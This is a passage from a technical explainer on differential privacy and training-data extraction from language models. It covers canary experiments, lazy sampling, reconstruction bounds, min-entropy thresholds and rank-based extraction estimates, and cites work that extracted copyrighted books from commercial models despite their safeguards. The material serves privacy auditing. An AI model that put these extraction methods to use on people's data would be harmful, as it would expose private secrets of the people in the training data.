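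The measured leakage almost reached the bound. A general formula much stricter than L(p₀) would therefore be wrong for this model.

The theorem limits the average leakage across models, and a few models leak much more than the rest. If the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve, the spread at σ = 2.875 makes the average about three times the typical value. An experimenter who trains just one model will usually see less leakage than the average.

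### GPT-2 and a card number

Stock and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 (continued its training) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They added the prompt "John Doe's credit card number is", followed by sixteen random digits, to the training data. To keep private training accurate, they used large batches of 1,024 records, froze the layers that represent individual tokens, and chose a low learning rate because training diverged at higher ones.

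Private fine-tuning made the model moderately worse at predicting text, giving a perplexity of 45 compared with 38 for ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 45 is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens.

Without noise or clipping, the model gave the card number a probability of 67% after the prompt, which left 0.6 of the number's original 53 bits of uncertainty. Stock and colleagues stopped this run early. For private training, they used noise levels (σ) between 0.3 and 0.5 and trained for 186,000 steps. When the canary appeared as often as any other record, its leakage was negligible. They then made the canary up to 280 times as frequent to get a measurable signal. At these higher frequencies, less noise led to more leakage, but even at σ = 0.3 the attack could not fully recover the number.

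The published privacy accounting does not appear to cover this more frequent canary. Stock and colleagues calculate the bound with a sampling rate of 2.81 × 10⁻⁴, which is the rate for one ordinary record among about 3.6 million with batches of 1,024. Such a record is used in about 52 of the 186,000 steps, whereas a canary sampled 280 times as often is used in about 14,600. Stock and colleagues do not mention using a higher rate for the canary.

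The difference in sampling rates is large enough to remove the guarantee. For a record sampled at the higher rate, the worst-case Rényi divergence is several thousand nats even at σ = 0.5, while the card number contains only 36.8 nats of information. The GPT-2 result is therefore a measurement of one heavily repeated number, and no theorem guarantees it. It does suggest a wide margin for ordinary records, because the repeated number leaked less than the bound allows for a record that training uses far less often.

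The GPT-2 experiment also relied on individual models. Stock and colleagues assumed, based on evidence from the n-gram model, that retraining would hardly change the secret's probability.

### Lazy sampling

Stock and colleagues calculated the probability that GPT-2 would print the card number, without waiting for it to do so. They fed the known digits to the model and multiplied the probabilities it gave to each token to get the probability p of the whole number. An attacker who samples from the same prompt needs about 1/p attempts. With this shortcut, which they call lazy sampling, one calculation replaces two samples when p is 67% and 10¹⁶ samples when the model has learned nothing about the number.

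The method also works with temperature and top-k sampling, provided each token's probability is adjusted as the sampling software would adjust it. It does not work for attacks that start each sample with a different passage from the internet, because there is then no simple formula for the overall chance of producing the secret. Lazy sampling also requires knowing the secret, so it is useful for testing but not for extraction.

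*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a general measure. If a model has probability p of producing a text in one sample, the chance that it produces the text at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The researchers tested this by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

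A test that uses greedy decoding can miss memorised text. In one example, a model had memorised a fifty-token continuation, but at the 37th token the correct choice was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token instead and never produced the passage. Sampling from the forty most probable tokens produced it with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. Seventeen attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

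### Memorised sentences that hardly ever appear

Stock and colleagues used lazy sampling to look for training sentences at risk of extraction from a model trained without differential privacy. For each sentence, they calculated the probability that the model would generate it and a calibrated loss, which is the model's loss on the sentence minus the loss of a second model trained on other data. A strongly negative calibrated loss means the first model predicts the sentence much better than the second, which suggests memorisation.

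| Training sentence | Probability of generating it | Samples needed, about | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advertisement" | 10⁻²·⁵ | 300 | +0.10 |
| A Daily Caller News Foundation copyright notice | 10⁻³·⁵ | 3,000 | −0.18 |
| "Subject: Games Day News and Rumours: Non Dark Eldar" | 10⁻³·⁶ | 4,000 | −9.81 |
| "Antarctic expeditioners honour traditional solstice swim" | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | −11.3 |
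| "Homepage image courtesy of the Canadian Space Agency" | 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ | +1.29 |

Stock and colleagues label these examples as WikiText-103, but say the experiment used three sets of a million samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The sentences fit OpenWebText much better, since "Advertisement" and copyright notices are typical of web pages, not Wikipedia articles.

The first two sentences come up often because they are common phrases, and the model is no more likely to produce them than a model that has not seen them. The gaming headline is both memorised and easy to generate. An attack that drew 200,000 samples, as the 2021 attack on GPT-2 did, would produce it about fifty times. The Antarctic headline shows the strongest sign of memorisation in the table, but the same attack would have only about one chance in 50,000 of producing it.

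That low probability applies to an attacker who gives the model none of the sentence. Someone who types "Antarctic expeditioners honour" needs the model to produce only the last three words, so the chance of success could be far higher. Stock and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the attack they analysed.

### Pythia-410m in 2026

Che and colleagues repeated the design with Pythia-410m, an openly available model with 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for three passes over the data, at seven privacy levels with ε from 0.05 to 16, and planted each canary one, two, four or eight times. This gave 28 private settings, with 32 canaries in each.

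The researchers measured counterfactual memorisation, the difference between the model's score on a canary when the canary was in the training data and when it was not. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the canary's tokens. In all 28 private settings, the difference was at most 0.006 in either direction, which they regard as no measurable memorisation, and no extraction attempt succeeded.

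| Copies of the canary | Memorisation without privacy | Memorisation with privacy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.552 | 0.006 |

Private training clearly helps when the data contain eight copies of a secret. With one copy, even the non-private model memorised almost nothing, so the private result is weak evidence on whether DP-SGD protects a secret that occurs once. The models were trained for only three passes over the data, compared with 100 in the 2019 experiment. The non-private run did not use clipping, so the comparison again shows the combined effect of clipping and noise.

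Results from most of the 28 settings could not have contradicted the theory. For a single copy, the theoretical limit on the memorisation score is 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.96 at ε = 4, so a measured score near zero does not test the limit. Che and colleagues identify eight settings in which the limit was low enough for a violation to show up, and they found no violations in any of them.

The canaries in the Pythia experiment were ordinary-looking text sampled from the original model, rather than random numbers, so that unusual tokens would not make them stand out. Carlini and colleagues recommend highly unusual canaries for approximating the worst case and natural ones for an average case. By that standard, this experiment is closer to an average case. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) likewise saw no extraction at ε = 5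 in four models, even for details repeated fifty times.

### Why measured leakage is so low

The worst-case record pushes every gradient sum in the same direction by the full clipping length, but an ordinary sentence's gradient changes direction as the model learns and shrinks once the model predicts the sentence well. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes tests on classifiers with artificial gradients that keep a constant direction and almost the full clipping length. These gradients gave the highest estimates of leakage, and the estimates fell when the record took part in fewer steps.

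The n-gram experiment came close to these worst-case conditions. The number was used in every step, and no other record changed the parameters. In GPT-2, an ordinary record is used in about one step in 3,600, and millions of other records change the same parameters. The privacy accounting already includes the low sampling rate, but it also assumes that an attacker can subtract the contributions of all the other records.

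That attacker also sees every intermediate update. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts this assumption with one where the attacker sees only the finished model. According to *It's Our Loss* (2024), early tests that used only the final model found leakage far below the bound. Nasr and co-authors later matched the bound by letting the attacker see every update, though only for worst-case data sets.

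However, keeping the updates secret does not reliably add protection. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), the attacker sees only the final model but inserts a specially designed gradient at every step, and hiding the updates then adds no privacy. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) uses the worst possible starting parameters, since the privacy proof allows any, and this brought the measured leakage much closer to the proven bound, even for natural data.

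A developer therefore can't treat the gap between measurement and bound as a fixed safety margin. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to the same ε and δ with different training settings and found large differences in how much they memorised. Settings chosen for accuracy often led to more memorisation. A developer who measures little memorisation in one model may therefore find more in another with the same guarantee.

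### When an attack recovers nothing

If a test extracts none of 32 canaries, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Lazy sampling avoids this problem for a particular prompt and decoding method because it can measure probabilities far below one in 32, but it does not show what a different prompt would produce.

A stronger attack may also exist. *Bounding training data reconstruction in DP-SGD* gives an upper limit on reconstruction and an attack whose success matches that limit in experiments. An evaluator who tried only weaker attacks on the same models would have underestimated the risk.

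How much memorisation a canary test finds can also depend on how the canary appears in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models without differential privacy to rewrite e-mails that ended in a four-digit code. When the training input contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it from the rest of the e-mail, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code but the models still had to produce it, they could learn to recall it reliably.

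A planted code's exposure also depended on the other codes in the training data. In one of the models, codes that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure when other codes were repeated up to 64 times, but exposure fell to the level expected without memorisation when every code appeared twice.

Che and colleagues give an extreme example of how extraction can depend on the prompt, also in models trained without differential privacy. They fine-tuned models on documents in which a secret followed a reserved trigger phrase. Prompting with the trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the prompt a tester would have expected to precede the secret never recovered it.

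## How many bits a secret needs to be safe

Even if one attack recovers nothing, a better one might succeed. To know in advance which secrets a given ε protects, a developer needs a limit that covers every attack. Balle and colleagues framed the problem this way in 2022 and called it reconstruction robustness. In 2026, Che and colleagues worked out how hard a secret must be to guess for such a limit to hold.

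### An attacker who has every other record

The attacker in reconstruction robustness has the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. For the missing record, the attacker has only a prior, which gives the values the record might take and the probability of each. In the bank example, the attacker has read all the other chats, knows that the last one contains a card number, and has to work out the number.

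An attack can succeed by recovering a record exactly or by meeting a looser standard, such as making a licence plate in a photograph legible. As before, the baseline κ is the attacker's best chance of success without the model. Training is reconstruction robust at level γ if no attack succeeds with probability above γ, whatever the other records contain. Balle and colleagues show that ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 guarantees this robustness with γ = e^ε × κ.

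This resembles the rule p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀, but p₀ is specific to one attack on one particular secret, whereas the baseline κ applies to a kind of secret and limits the average success rate over all the values the secret might have. Suppose the secret is a surname and one customer in 120 is called Smith, roughly the share in the United States. An attacker without the model does best by guessing Smith, so κ is 1/120. That guess never exposes a customer with a very unusual surname, so that customer may be much safer than κ indicates.

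Hardly any real attacker has all the other records. Balle and colleagues assume such an attacker because a limit that holds for it also holds for weaker ones, and because differential privacy compares training runs that differ in a single record.

They also prove a result in the opposite direction. Suppose the missing record has two possible values and the attacker considers one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. If replacing a record changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most e^ε, no model can make the less likely value the better guess, so seeing the model doesn't help. Conversely, if the model never helps any attacker make a two-way guess of this kind, the training procedure is ε-differentially private.

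### The limit for m guesses

Che and colleagues describe the privacy guarantee with a trade-off function. A test for whether a particular record was in the training data has a false-alarm rate α, the chance that it reports the record when the record was absent, and a miss rate, the chance that it fails to report the record when it was present. Accepting more false alarms allows fewer misses. A trade-off function f sets a minimum miss rate for each α, and training is f-differentially private if no test on any pair of neighbouring data sets can go below that minimum. The test therefore detects the record with probability at most 1 − f(α). If the model reveals nothing, f(α) = 1 − α, and the test detects the record no more often than it raises false alarms.

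In their extraction game, a record consists of an opening the attacker knows, such as "My card number is", followed by a secret z. The attacker can send any number of prompts, choose each one based on earlier answers, and read the model's full next-token probabilities. The attacker then submits a list of at most m candidates and wins if z is on it. The limit applies to the list because a payment site may lock an account after a few wrong numbers, while an attacker can prompt a downloaded model almost without limit. The baseline κ is now the total prior probability of the m most likely values.

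Che and colleagues prove that no attack wins with probability above 1 − f(κ). The proof turns the extraction attack into a membership test.

1. **Fix the secret and the other records.** Count it as an alarm whenever the attacker's list contains z. If the developer trained with the record, the alarm rate is the attack's success rate for this secret. If the developer trained without it, the alarm rate is a false-alarm rate, α_z. By the definition of f, the success rate is at most 1 − f(α_z).
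2. **Average over all possible secrets.** The curve 1 − f is concave, so the average of 1 − f(α_z) is at most 1 − f(average α_z).
3. **Limit the average false-alarm rate.** Without the record, neither the model nor the list has any connection to z. The chance that the list contains z is simply the list's prior probability, which is at most κ.
4. **Combine the two.** The curve 1 − f never falls as α rises, so the success rate is at most 1 − f(κ).

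For a random card number, the third step gives the false-alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁶ that defeats a search through every possible number.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) had already derived a limit of this form for a single guess. Che and colleagues extended it to adaptive prompting and lists of guesses, and showed when an attack can reach it. For the common kinds of guarantee, it becomes:

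| Guarantee | Limit on the attacker's success |
|---|---|
| ε, with δ = 0 | the smallest of 1, e^ε κ and 1 − e^−ε(1 − κ) |
| ε and δ | the smallest of 1, e^ε κ + δ and 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ − κ) |
| Gaussian, with parameter μ | Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ) |

In the last row, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and μ is the largest shift that one record can cause, in standard deviations of the noise. In the earlier example of 200 steps with σ = 5, each using every record, μ = √200/5, or about 2.83. For a random sixteen-digit number, κ = 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to a point 8.22 standard deviations below the mean. The record can raise that point by at most 2.83, to 5.39 below the mean, where the probability is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. For a four-digit PIN, the same calculation gives 0.19, compared with 0.34 from the Rényi limit.

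This simple form does not hold when each step uses a random batch.

### A procedure that reaches the limit

A better proof could not lower the limit for f-differential privacy in general, because Che and colleagues construct a procedure that reaches it. The procedure releases a set of m candidates instead of a language model. Suppose there are N equally likely secrets. If the data contain exactly one record with the known opening, the procedure does one of two things:

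- With probability a, it picks at random among the sets of m candidates that include the true secret.
- Otherwise, it picks at random among all sets of m candidates.

Unless the data contain exactly one such record, it always picks among all the sets. The attacker submits the released set as its guesses. With a = (1 − f(κ) − κ)/(1 − κ), where κ = m/N, the attack succeeds with probability exactly 1 − f(κ).

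For a random six-digit code, one guess and ε = 8, a procedure could publish the true code deliberately about 0.3% of the time and a random code otherwise. The true code then appears with probability 2,981 in a million if the record is in the data, compared with one in a million if it is not. The ratio is e⁸, the largest the guarantee allows. Every other code becomes slightly less likely when the record is present, by a factor well within the guarantee.

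DP-SGD does not work like this, so a developer may be able to prove a lower limit from details such as its noise level.

The attack matches the limit exactly only when all secrets are equally likely. Che and colleagues leave open how much an attacker can achieve for a given uneven prior. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* compares a related limit with the best possible attack on a simple procedure that adds Gaussian noise to the secret. The attack nearly reaches the limit for equally likely secrets but falls short of it for passwords and names. Limits of this kind may therefore overstate the risk for uneven priors.

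### The threshold

Suppose a developer wants the attacker's chance of success to be at most τ, and the guarantee has δ = 0. Since the success rate is at most e^ε κ, it is enough that

κ ≤ τ × e^−ε

Min-entropy, written H, converts this into bits. It is minus log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value, so each guess has a prior probability of at most 2^−H, and m guesses together have at most m × 2^−H. The secret is therefore safe if

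H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

Each unit of ε adds 1.44 bits to the requirement. Doubling the number of guesses adds one bit, and cutting the acceptable risk by a factor of ten adds 3.3 bits.

| ε | One guess, 1% risk | 1,000 guesses, 1% risk | One guess, one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 bits | 18.1 bits | 21.4 bits |
| 3 | 11.0 bits | 20.9 bits | 24.3 bits |
| 8 | 18.2 bits | 28.2 bits | 31.5 bits |
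| 16 | 29.7 bits | 39.7 bits | 43.0 bits |

Che and colleagues show that the threshold is exact for equally likely secrets and every τ up to 1/2. If a secret has fewer bits than the formula requires, some ε-differentially private procedure that releases a set of candidates leaks it with probability above τ. If the secret occurs in k records, kε replaces ε.

Che and colleagues checked the threshold with a procedure that releases noisy counts of each possible secret at ε = 1. The attacker had four guesses. The formula requires 6.77 bits to limit the risk to 10%, and the measured success rate crossed 10% at that point. A ten-bit secret leaked about 1% of the time.

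At ε = 8, the limits for some familiar secrets are:

| Secret | Min-entropy | Limit, one guess | Limit, 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 16-digit number | 53.2 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Random 7-digit number | 23.3 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.30 |
| Surname, if one person in 120 is called Smith | 6.9 bits | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The sixteen-digit number has 25 more bits than it needs, even against a thousand guesses. The seven-digit number is safe against one guess but not against a thousand, so its safety depends on how many wrong guesses the attacker can tolerate. For the surname, the guarantee at ε = 8 rules out almost nothing. Even at ε = 1, a surname would need 8.1 bits to keep the risk from a single guess at 1%.

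The number of possible values can overstate how safe a secret is. A surname would have 16.6 bits if a hundred thousand surnames were equally likely, but some are more common, and an attacker tries those first. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value, which makes it a cautious measure when the attacker has several guesses. In the noisy-count experiment, one secret had a min-entropy of 2.5 bits, so four guesses could have had a combined prior probability of up to 71%. The actual total was 35.5%, because the other three guesses were less likely than the first. The attack succeeded 41% of the time, only slightly more often than guessing without the released counts.

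#### Choosing ε for a particular secret

*A Unified Framework* asks which ε would protect a given kind of secret. It measures protection by the attacker's advantage, (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior), which is the share of the distance from the prior probability to certainty that the attacker gains. To keep the advantage at or below 5% for even the likeliest value, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the required values are:

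| Secret | Largest suitable ε |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron e-mail, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a user | 0.25 |

The random number and the password have the same format, yet the password needs an ε about seventy times smaller. These figures imply that the most likely password has a prior probability of about 18% (2.4 bits) and the most likely name about 0.5% (7.5 bits). Both priors are estimates. For the password, the researchers assumed that popularity follows Zipf's law, under which a few values are extremely common. For the names, they used GPT-2 to score candidates found in 500 e-mail passages.

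The strict requirement for passwords comes from the most popular ones. At ε = 1, an attacker's advantage can reach 24% for the likeliest password but stays far below 5% for the median one, so this setting protects people with unusual passwords well but does little for those who use 123456789.

#### When δ is above zero

With a positive δ, the limit e^ε κ becomes e^ε κ + δ, so log₂(m/τ) in the threshold becomes log₂(m/(τ − δ)). This changes almost nothing for a risk of 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, but if the acceptable risk τ is δ or less, no number of bits is enough.

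A developer who knows the noise level can get a lower threshold than the reported (ε, δ) pair gives. For example, a run with Gaussian noise that uses every record in each step might have a Rényi curve of d_α = 0.91α. Mironov's conversion gives this run ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which puts the threshold at 18.2 bits for one guess at 1% risk. The run's trade-off function has μ ≈ 1.35, and applying the Gaussian limit directly lowers the threshold to about 13.0 bits. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, so it narrowly meets the lower threshold.

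#### An attacker who would accept anyone's secret

So far, the attacker has wanted one particular record, but a thief might be satisfied with any customer's card number. Cummings and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that the attacker doesn't know the other records, only the distribution from which all n records were drawn independently. ε-differential privacy then limits the probability of matching at least one record to n × e^ε × κ. This raises the number of bits the secret needs by log₂(n), which is about 20 for a million records. At ε = 8, with one guess and a 1% risk, the secret then needs about 38 bits, which is fewer than a random sixteen-digit number has.

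Matching somebody's secret may be easy even without a model. If ten thousand customers have random four-digit PINs, any PIN the attacker names belongs to at least one of them with probability 63%. Cummings and colleagues therefore stress that a success rate means little until it is compared with this baseline. If success instead means matching the secret of a customer picked at random from the data, the factor n disappears and the limit is again e^ε × κ.

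### Subtracting what the attacker already knows

The prior in these formulas is conditional on everything the attacker knows, so a real card number can have far fewer than 53 bits:

| What the attacker knows | Possible numbers left | Bits | Limit at ε = 8, one guess | Limit, 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and all 16 digits are random | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Six issuer digits and the check-digit rule | 10⁹ | 29.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 |
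| Eight issuer digits and the check-digit rule | 10⁷ | 23.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.30 |
| Six issuer digits, the last four digits and the check-digit rule | 10⁵ | 16.6 | 0.03 | above 0.999 |

The facts in the last row are easy to find. The name of the bank often narrows down the issuer digits, and receipts commonly show the last four. Together with the check-digit rule, these digits remove almost 37 of the 53 bits and leave the card number below the 1% threshold for even a single guess. The table assumes that the remaining numbers are equally likely. If the bank issues numbers in sequence, for instance, an attacker who knows roughly when the customer got the card has fewer candidates.

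Other documents in the training data also lower the count if they contain some of the digits, even if the attacker has never seen them. Sometimes a developer does not know whether such a document exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that another chat contains the whole number. Che and colleagues cover this uncertainty by averaging κ over the possible versions of the other data. The average here is about 0.01, which at ε = 8 gives a limit of 99.97% on the attacker's chance of success. Their proof also works for each version separately, which gives a much lower limit. The attacker may always succeed in the 1% of cases with another copy, but the limit is still 3 × 10⁻¹³ in the other 99%, so the overall limit is about 1%.

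#### Estimating the baseline for ordinary text

Nobody knows the exact prior for a sentence in an e-mail, so a common substitute is the probability assigned by a language model that has not seen the record. The sentence's surprisal is minus log₂ of that probability. But an attacker starts by guessing the most likely sentence, which may not be the one that was written, and min-entropy is the surprisal of that first guess. If the model gives the true ending a probability of one in 30,000 and some other ending 25%, the surprisal of the true ending is about 15 bits, but the min-entropy is at most 2 bits.

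Che and colleagues therefore searched for the likeliest ending directly. A longer text can never be more probable than its own beginning, so their program always extended the most probable beginning found so far. It could stop once it found a complete ending at least as probable as every unexplored beginning, because no other ending could then be more probable. The search finished for 80–87% of their canaries, and for the rest it gave a range for κ.

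The search results often disagreed with surprisal. At ε = 4, limiting the risk to 10% for one guess requires 9.09 bits. In one set of 240 canaries, 140 were above this threshold by surprisal but below it according to the search. The same was true of 58 canaries in another set of 120.

Even an exact search measures only how well one language model can guess. An attacker with a better model, or with knowledge of the people in the e-mails, has a higher κ. Balle and colleagues see an advantage in reducing the attacker to a single number, because a developer can discuss that number with people who know the data. They also suggest that the estimate may not need to be very cautious, because the limit already assumes that the attacker has every other record. But that assumption doesn't cover what an attacker can easily find outside those records, such as the card's issuer digits and last four digits.

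### Adding a record or replacing one

*A Unified Framework* proves the tighter limit that Liu and colleagues quote:

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

For one value in a thousand at ε = 8, it gives 75%, while 1 − f(κ) gives 99.97%. Both theorems are correct, but neighbouring datasets in Che and colleagues' extraction theorem differ by adding or removing a record, while those in *A Unified Framework* always differ by replacing one.

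Replacement leads to a short proof through Bayes' rule. Before seeing the model, the attacker's odds of being right are p₀/(1 − p₀). Whichever value the record has, the probability of any particular model changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Seeing the model can therefore multiply the odds by at most e^ε:

p₁/(1 − p₁) ≤ e^ε × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Solving for p₁ gives the formula. Balle and colleagues cite an earlier result on secrets with finitely many values, which reduces to the same formula when all values are equally likely.

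The proof fails if ε is defined for adding or removing one record. Replacing a record then takes one removal and one addition, so it can change the probability of a given model by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

The procedure that releases candidates shows that this happens. With a thousand possible values, one guess and ε = 8 for adding or removing a record, it publishes the true value 99.97% of the time, so 75% is not a valid limit for it. Changing the secret in the record changes the probability of some outputs by a factor of about three million, so the procedure's ε is 14.9 when measured by replacement. With ε = 14.9, the replacement formula also gives 99.97%.

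The difference matters only for secrets that are easy to guess or risks that are high. For a random sixteen-digit number, both formulas give 3 × 10⁻¹³. Che and colleagues leave the exact threshold for replacement open, but *A Unified Framework* supplies it for one guess, δ = 0 and equally likely values. There, a procedure called randomised response, which reports the true value with a fixed probability and otherwise a random wrong one, reaches the limit exactly. The resulting threshold is

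H ≥ log₂(1 + e^ε(1 − τ)/τ)

At ε = 8 and a 1% risk, this is less than 0.02 bits below Che and colleagues' threshold. At a 50% risk, it is one bit below.

The usual analysis of DP-SGD with independently sampled batches considers adding or removing a record. Putting that ε into the replacement formula will understate the risk for PINs, surnames and other guessable secrets. Doubling ε first makes the formula valid, but for a secret with a thousand possible values it raises the limit to 99.99%, slightly above the 99.97% that Che and colleagues' formula gives directly.

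## Private models that still emit guessable training text

A guarantee on p₁/p₀ allows a high p₁ when the text is easy to guess, which may not reassure the text's owner. If a chatbot recites a novel, the publisher may not care whether the output depends on one particular copy in the training data. Liu and colleagues argue from such cases that differential privacy is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent extraction.

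Suppose a developer trains a model on a large collection that leaves out one web page containing a famous speech, and the model still continues the speech correctly 30% of the time. If the training is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding the page must keep that rate between 27% and 33%. The definition limits decreases as well as increases, so a strict privacy setting guarantees that the speech keeps appearing.

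*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests on commercial models in August and September 2025, and concludes that extraction of books under copyright remains a risk despite the providers' safeguards. Extraction from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took many more attempts, 20 times as many in one comparison, and the model eventually refused to continue.

### Two theorems and what their proofs show

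Liu and colleagues start from the game behind differential privacy, in which the attacker sees two candidate records and must say which one the developer used. They compute the attacker's advantage relative to a baseline of 1/2, the success rate of blind guessing. With δ = 0, this advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For extraction, they set the baseline to zero, so the advantage equals p₁, which they bound with the replacement formula e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

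Their first theorem states that resisting the distinguishing game does not imply resisting extraction. The proof observes that the extraction limit is the higher of the two whenever

p₀ > (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1)

This threshold is 0.24 at ε = 1 and approaches 1/3 as ε grows. The second theorem states the reverse, that resisting extraction does not imply resisting the distinguishing game, and its proof points to small values of p₀, where the distinguishing limit is the higher one. (The first proof adds that when p₀ is below 1/3, the condition holds only for ε below 1.94. That is the value for p₀ = 0.3, and it grows without limit as p₀ approaches 1/3.)

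A proof of either theorem needs a procedure that meets the privacy guarantee and emits the training text. Comparing the upper limits on distinguishing and extraction is not enough. At ε = 1 and p₀ = 0.5, these limits are 0.46 and 0.73 respectively, but a procedure that always releases a model that produces only blank output satisfies both and never emits the text.

Part of the gap also comes from subtracting the baseline on one side only. At ε = 0, as *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* points out, the attacker succeeds exactly as often as without the model, so the extraction limit is p₀ while the distinguishing limit is 0. Measuring both advantages from their baselines changes the extraction limit to

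(e^ε − 1)p₀ / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p₀)

This is 0 at ε = 0 and exceeds the distinguishing limit only when p₀ is above 1/2.

The first theorem is still true, and a simple example proves it. Suppose a training procedure does not use its data and always releases the same model, which outputs the speech when prompted. Its ε is 0, so nobody can tell from the model whether any record was in the data. Yet p₁ and p₀ are both 1. Che and colleagues likewise note, in their own framework, that a procedure that never uses the data can already output any text that has a substantial prior probability.

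The second theorem also has a simple example. A procedure could release a fixed model with a note stating whether a certain customer's chat was in the training data. The note reveals membership with certainty, so the procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε with δ = 0, but the random card number in the chat is as hard to guess as before.

Che and colleagues built a less artificial case by training Pythia-410m so that, at each of four positions, the true token and three others were about equally likely. A test based on the model's loss separated the secret from unseen text perfectly. Even an attacker who reads every probability has 256 equally plausible secrets to choose from, so sixteen guesses should succeed at most 6.25% of the time. The researchers recovered the secret in one of sixteen such trials, which is too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

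### Where the two risks part in GPT-2

To see how often this happens in ordinary text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Enron e-mails without differential privacy. They then compared the probabilities of short e-mail fragments under the fine-tuned model and under a prior based on the original GPT-2. Some fragments were likely under both, while others became far more likely through fine-tuning but remained improbable.

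This comparison takes p₀ from the original GPT-2, which was not trained on any of the Enron training set. In a guarantee about single records, p₀ comes from a model trained on all the other e-mails. That model would have learned the company's standard disclaimers and the way its staff sign off, so for such phrases the true p₀ is probably higher than the one used here, and the true ratio lower.

The same distinction helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference predicts extraction. Liu and colleagues tested four membership scores. Two use only the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and these correlated more strongly with extraction risk. The other two correct for how predictable the text is anyway, one using how well the text compresses and the other using its loss under a second model. The uncorrected scores track p₁, while the corrected ones are closer to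 p₁/p₀. The most accurate membership score, which uses the second model, had the weakest correlation with extraction.

Extraction and membership inference also put different texts at risk. Form e-mails and boilerplate notices were easy to extract, as were some passages with very unusual wording whose opening nearly determined the rest. Membership risk depended mainly on how much fine-tuning had improved the model's predictions for a text, and the text's simplicity and repetitiveness predicted it only weakly.

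### Counting the queries an attacker needs

A ratio cannot limit p₁, so Liu and colleagues propose a definition that limits it directly. A model served through an interface is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any run of l or more tokens from those texts. If the best single query succeeds with probability p for the most exposed run, then b = −log₂ p. A run that greedy decoding always prints has b = 0, while b = 32 means about four billion queries on average.

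The level b applies to a single run that the attacker is targeting. If the attacker would accept any of M protected runs, the difficulty falls by at most log₂ M bits. With a million runs at b = 32, each query could produce one of them with probability up to about one in 4,300.

Measuring b requires the best decoding settings, which differ from text to text. Liu and colleagues therefore rank each correct token among the model's possible next tokens, from most to least probable. If the correct token has rank r, the r − 1 tokens above it are at least as probable at any temperature, so its probability cannot exceed 1/r. An attacker can come close to 1/r by keeping only the top r tokens and raising the temperature until they are almost equally likely. The product of the 1/r values over the whole run is an upper bound on the probability that one attempt succeeds.

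Here is a run of three tokens:

| Position | Probability of the correct token | Rank | Best achievable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 1/4 |

Ordinary sampling produces the run with probability 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.009, or about once in 111 attempts on average. Greedy decoding never produces it, because the second token is not the most probable one. Sampling from only the top two tokens also fails, because the third token is not among them. With the best settings at each position, the probability is 1/8, so b = 3. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary sampling.

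Near misses like this are common. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that the usual extraction methods leave around 90% of partly memorised training data unexplored, including text in which the model ranks all but a few tokens first. Liu and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on about 900,000 overlapping 50-token runs of web text. Even with 100,000 attempts, at most about 1.5% of the runs were extractable under the probabilistic measure of Hayes and colleagues with the forty most probable tokens, because the rest contained a token outside the top forty. The rank-based estimate does not have this limit.

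#### What the estimate assumes about the attacker

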